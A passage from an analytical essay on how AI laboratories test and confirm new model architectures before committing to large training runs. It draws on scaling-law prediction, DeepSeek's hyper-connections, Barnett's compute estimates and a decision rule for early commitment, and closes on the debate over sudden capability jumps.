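Small models can't use so many chips efficiently, so the first two rows understate the time and cost. But even if those figures are a hundred times too low, the two stages would still cost less than the confirmation run, which takes only 0.2% of the compute of the full run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so the expense would be very small for a laboratory with a similar budget.

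OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the fitted trend matters because extensive tuning is not feasible in a very large run. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably across sizes. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. Models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute also gave good predictions of GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

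A ten-thousandth of the compute for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 5 × 10²² FLOP, or three and a half hours on 10,000 H100s. However, OpenAI predicted the loss of only one design, shortly after the full run had started, so the result shows that the company understood its own training method but doesn't show that it could choose between two architectures.

To test architectural ideas, Ant Group built a system that *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) calls a wind tunnel. For each idea, the team trains five models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters. Fixed formulas set each model's learning rate, batch size and amount of text, so researchers don't have to tune every run. The formulas for the learning rate and batch size came from nearly a thousand earlier experiments. The team reports that it can predict the final loss to within 0.01, and that the five runs together use 35% of the compute of its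 old test, which trained one larger model. It used the results to design Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters.

The team describes this as a 100-fold extrapolation, which roughly fits the parameter counts, but the gap in compute is much larger. The 6 × N × D rule puts the five runs at about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total and Ling-1T at about 6 × 10²⁴, at least 5,000 times as much as any single run. At these scales, an error of 0.01 nats is worth roughly 12% to 31% of compute, so the wind tunnel should detect a twofold gain but could miss a 1.1-fold gain unless the errors for the two designs cancel. The fixed formulas could also handicap a new design, as an unsuitable scaling rule did with Muon.

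### How hyper-connections reached a large model

Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, replace the transformer's single running signal with several parallel ones and learn how to read from them, write to them and mix them. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at DeepSeek in models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

At 27 billion parameters, the original version became unstable, and its loss jumped after about 12,000 steps. Each layer multiplies the signals by a mixing matrix, and together these matrices amplified some signals by up to 3,000 times. The researchers therefore required every matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. The product of such matrices is another of the same kind, so the amplification stays bounded. In practice it peaked at about 1.6, because the software meets the requirement only approximately.

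The constrained version's final loss was 0.021 lower than the baseline's, and its lead shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. According to Gundlach and colleagues' law, the baseline would need about 1.3 times the compute to match it at around 10²² FLOP.

Extra training time offsets part of this gain. The parallel signals add almost no arithmetic, but a simple implementation moves about eleven times as many numbers in and out of memory to maintain them. DeepSeek wrote specialised software that reduced the extra training time to 6.7%. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, measured an increase of 7% to 27% for the same design with their own efficient implementation. A 27% slowdown would cancel most of a 1.3-fold gain.

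DeepSeek then used the constrained version in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are used for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The technique took roughly two years to go from first proposal to a published large model. Publication dates are only a loose guide, though, because a laboratory may settle on a design long before publishing it.

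The loss still spiked unexpectedly and repeatedly during the full run, and returning to an earlier saved version of the model did not prevent more spikes. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, not to the hyper-connections. It limited the size of certain values, and whenever the loss spiked, it temporarily had the router use slightly older parameters, which made training about 20% slower during those periods. The company admits that it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work.

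DeepSeek reduced its risk by changing less elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports separate ablations of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict further than the next token, and of a method for balancing the load among experts. The company kept multi-token prediction unchanged in V4 because it had already worked in V3. It also trained both V4 models with dense attention at first, for a trillion tokens in the smaller one, before introducing sparse attention. The company concedes that keeping so many tested parts made the architecture relatively complex.

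Later tests suggest that DeepSeek was right to trust the new design but wrong about why it worked. In models with 15 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.678 for the baseline, 1.659 for DeepSeek's version and 1.660 for a version with no mixing, so the constrained mixing contributed almost nothing. In DeepSeek's own ablation, mixing accounted for most of the gain, 0.022 of 0.027 nats, but that mixing was unconstrained. The constraint that stabilized training probably also removed most of the benefit of mixing, while the learned reading and writing provided a similar gain.

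### Why confirmation takes longer than the runs

Ten training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, done one after another, would take a month on 10,000 H100s. Confirming that a new architecture works is likely to take longer, because researchers have to interpret each result and may have to return to smaller models if they find a problem. The architecture may also need its own rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as model size changes.

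Software adds further delay. Zhang and colleagues' simplified version of hyper-connections increased training time by 22.5% when they wrote it in a standard programming framework, but by only 2.4% with specialised code. Until someone writes that code, a good design can look too slow to use. Writing it makes little sense for a design that might fail, so a laboratory has to trust the design somewhat before it can measure its real speed.

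Some checks can't begin until a large run has finished. DeepSeek gradually lengthened V4's training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million, then fine-tuned the model, applied reinforcement learning and combined several specialised versions into one. A fault may appear at any of these steps, as MiniMax found when its linear attention caused precision problems during reinforcement learning. A three-day test of the first training stage gives little evidence about such faults.

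### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in Meta's open model Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett added up the training runs reported in each innovation's original paper. The table shows some of the architectural changes.

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
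|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2 minutes |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 23 minutes |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 hours |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.4 days |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.5 days |

The compute requirement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. Barnett expects the median requirement to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if the trend continues. The estimates cover whatever each paper reported, so some of this growth may reflect larger confirmation runs in recent papers.

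Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, and eight of those nine were faster ways to do mathematically equivalent operations. A laboratory can trust such a change quickly because it only has to check that the results match and the software runs faster. A new architecture computes something different, so its developers have no existing results that its output should match.

The figures mainly reflect the compute used to discover an innovation, rather than what a laboratory would need to trust it. Barnett points out that they leave out failed experiments and often miss later tests of an innovation at larger scale. Multi-token prediction gives a rough idea of how much compute those later tests can take. The original study used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's own experiments with the technique for V3 used another 1.7 × 10²³, nearly half as much.

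Confirming an effect that matters only at large scale can take years. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for model size and data in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took this long because the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the correction used about 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the computation used to train Gopher, the large model of the time. Ten thousand H100s could repeat them in about seven hours, but today's laboratories would need much larger experiments to find an error that matters only in today's largest models.

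Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2 took to train, or with eight H100s. But this count gives every innovation equal weight. If most of the benefit comes from a few designs whose gains grow with compute, as Forethought argues, a limit on the size of training runs would also limit that benefit.

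### When committing early pays

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between its existing architecture and an unproven one for a full run. The new design has a probability p of working. If it works, it gives a compute-equivalent gain of g, and if it fails, the whole run is wasted. The old design is certain to deliver a value of 1. Committing to the new one pays on average if p × g is greater than 1, or

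p > 1/g.

Dario Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, says that leading AI companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. By this rule, the laboratory needs to be 83% confident of a 1.2x gain, 50% confident of a 2x gain and 10% confident of a 10x gain.

A failed run rarely wastes everything, however. DeepSeek repaired V4's training while it was under way, and a laboratory can return to its old design if it notices a failure early. If a failure wastes a share w of the budget, the condition becomes

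p > w/(g − 1 + w).

Both rules assume that value rises in proportion to compute. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss, so value may more realistically rise with the logarithm of compute. In that case, a laboratory should be more cautious, because a second tenfold increase is worth no more than the first and a failure does relatively more damage.

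| Claimed gain | Confidence needed if failure wastes the whole run | If failure wastes 10% | If failure wastes 90% and value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 33% | 93% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 50% |

A fault that appears only during reinforcement learning is among the more expensive to discover, because by then the laboratory has paid for nearly all of the first training stage.

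Large claims are also less credible to begin with. Suppose that 1% of claims of a tenfold gain are true, compared with 20% of claims of a 1.2-fold gain. To reach the 10% confidence that the simple rule requires for the tenfold claim, the laboratory needs evidence 11 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To raise its confidence in the smaller claim from 20% to the required 83%, it needs evidence 20 times as likely. With these invented starting points, the laboratory needs weaker evidence for the more doubtful claim. It should also use a lower value of g than the small tests gave, to allow for selection bias.

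More importantly, the laboratory can test the design before it commits. If a test costs 0.2% as much as the run, takes no extra time and always gives the right answer, skipping it makes sense only if the laboratory is already about 98% sure of a tenfold gain, or 99.8% sure of a 1.2-fold gain. The case for committing early therefore depends almost entirely on how much the laboratory would lose by waiting for the test.

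Training compute has historically grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, which gives a way to estimate how far a delay sets a laboratory back. At that rate, a 1.2-fold gain is worth about seven weeks of growth, a twofold gain about six months, and a tenfold gain about 20 months. If a laboratory had to stand still during testing while its rivals kept growing, it could spend more than a year testing a design with a tenfold gain and still come out ahead, but only a few weeks testing one with a small gain. In practice, laboratories can test new designs while other work continues, so testing sets them back less than this.

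### The dispute over sudden jumps

In a talk quoted in Gary Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bets that researchers will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs new architectures, notes that Altman didn't claim to have found one. If someone found one, how suddenly AI improved would depend partly on how quickly laboratories could confirm the gain.

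Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models and then advance suddenly to superintelligence, a view he links to his earlier essay *Foom & Doom*. He thinks this AI would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence, so researchers could test and improve it much faster than they can language models.

Byrnes also draws on the history of language models to argue that researchers soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Some researchers think instead that any kind of AI offers many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes supports his view with his low estimate of progress since the transformer, less than a factor of ten, but he regards the analogy with language models as fairly weak evidence. If he is right, a new kind of AI would not need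 a long period of gradual refinement.

The usual argument is that a laboratory would have to confirm a new architecture in stages, which would take time and give warning. This is convincing for a design that needs a large run to show its full abilities, because a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about five months even on 100,000 H100s, and the earlier stages would already have shown an unusual gain. But a tenfold gain would let the laboratory match its best existing model in about two weeks on the same hardware, so the delay could be short.

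The reply fails if Byrnes is right about compute. If the new kind of AI needed only 10²³ FLOP, training it would take seven hours on 10,000 H100s, and the test model would already be the finished system. The disagreement is therefore about how much compute such an AI would need, which nobody knows. The largest known gains among language models grew with scale, which counts against very little compute being enough. But Byrnes is describing a different kind of system, so the language-model evidence has limited relevance.

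Even a design that needs a lot of compute could cause a larger jump if researchers found it late. Forethought points out that if a gain grows with scale, it is worth more the later a laboratory discovers it, because the laboratory can apply it to a larger run straight away. The design from the earlier example, which gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP, would give an 11-fold gain all at once if a laboratory first used it in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A late discovery is less likely, though, if rising compute makes the design easier to notice.

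If a laboratory kept its architecture secret, intermediate results would warn the laboratory, but outsiders might learn nothing until it released a product. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, for example, withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and architectural details, citing competition and safety. Secrecy also prevents independent tests, such as those that showed part of DeepSeek's hyper-connections to be unnecessary.

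Competition gives laboratories a reason to shorten the process. Skipping a three-day run saves little time, so a laboratory in a hurry would more likely cut back on repeated tuning or on checks of later training stages. Those cuts would raise the chance that a serious fault appears only in the finished model.

AI agents could speed up confirmation without removing these checks. Suppose confirmation takes six months: four for tuning, software and analysis, and two waiting for runs to finish. If agents did the human work ten times faster, the total would fall to 2.4 months, most of it waiting. More chips or smaller test models could shorten the wait, but smaller models would bring back the risk of choosing the wrong design.
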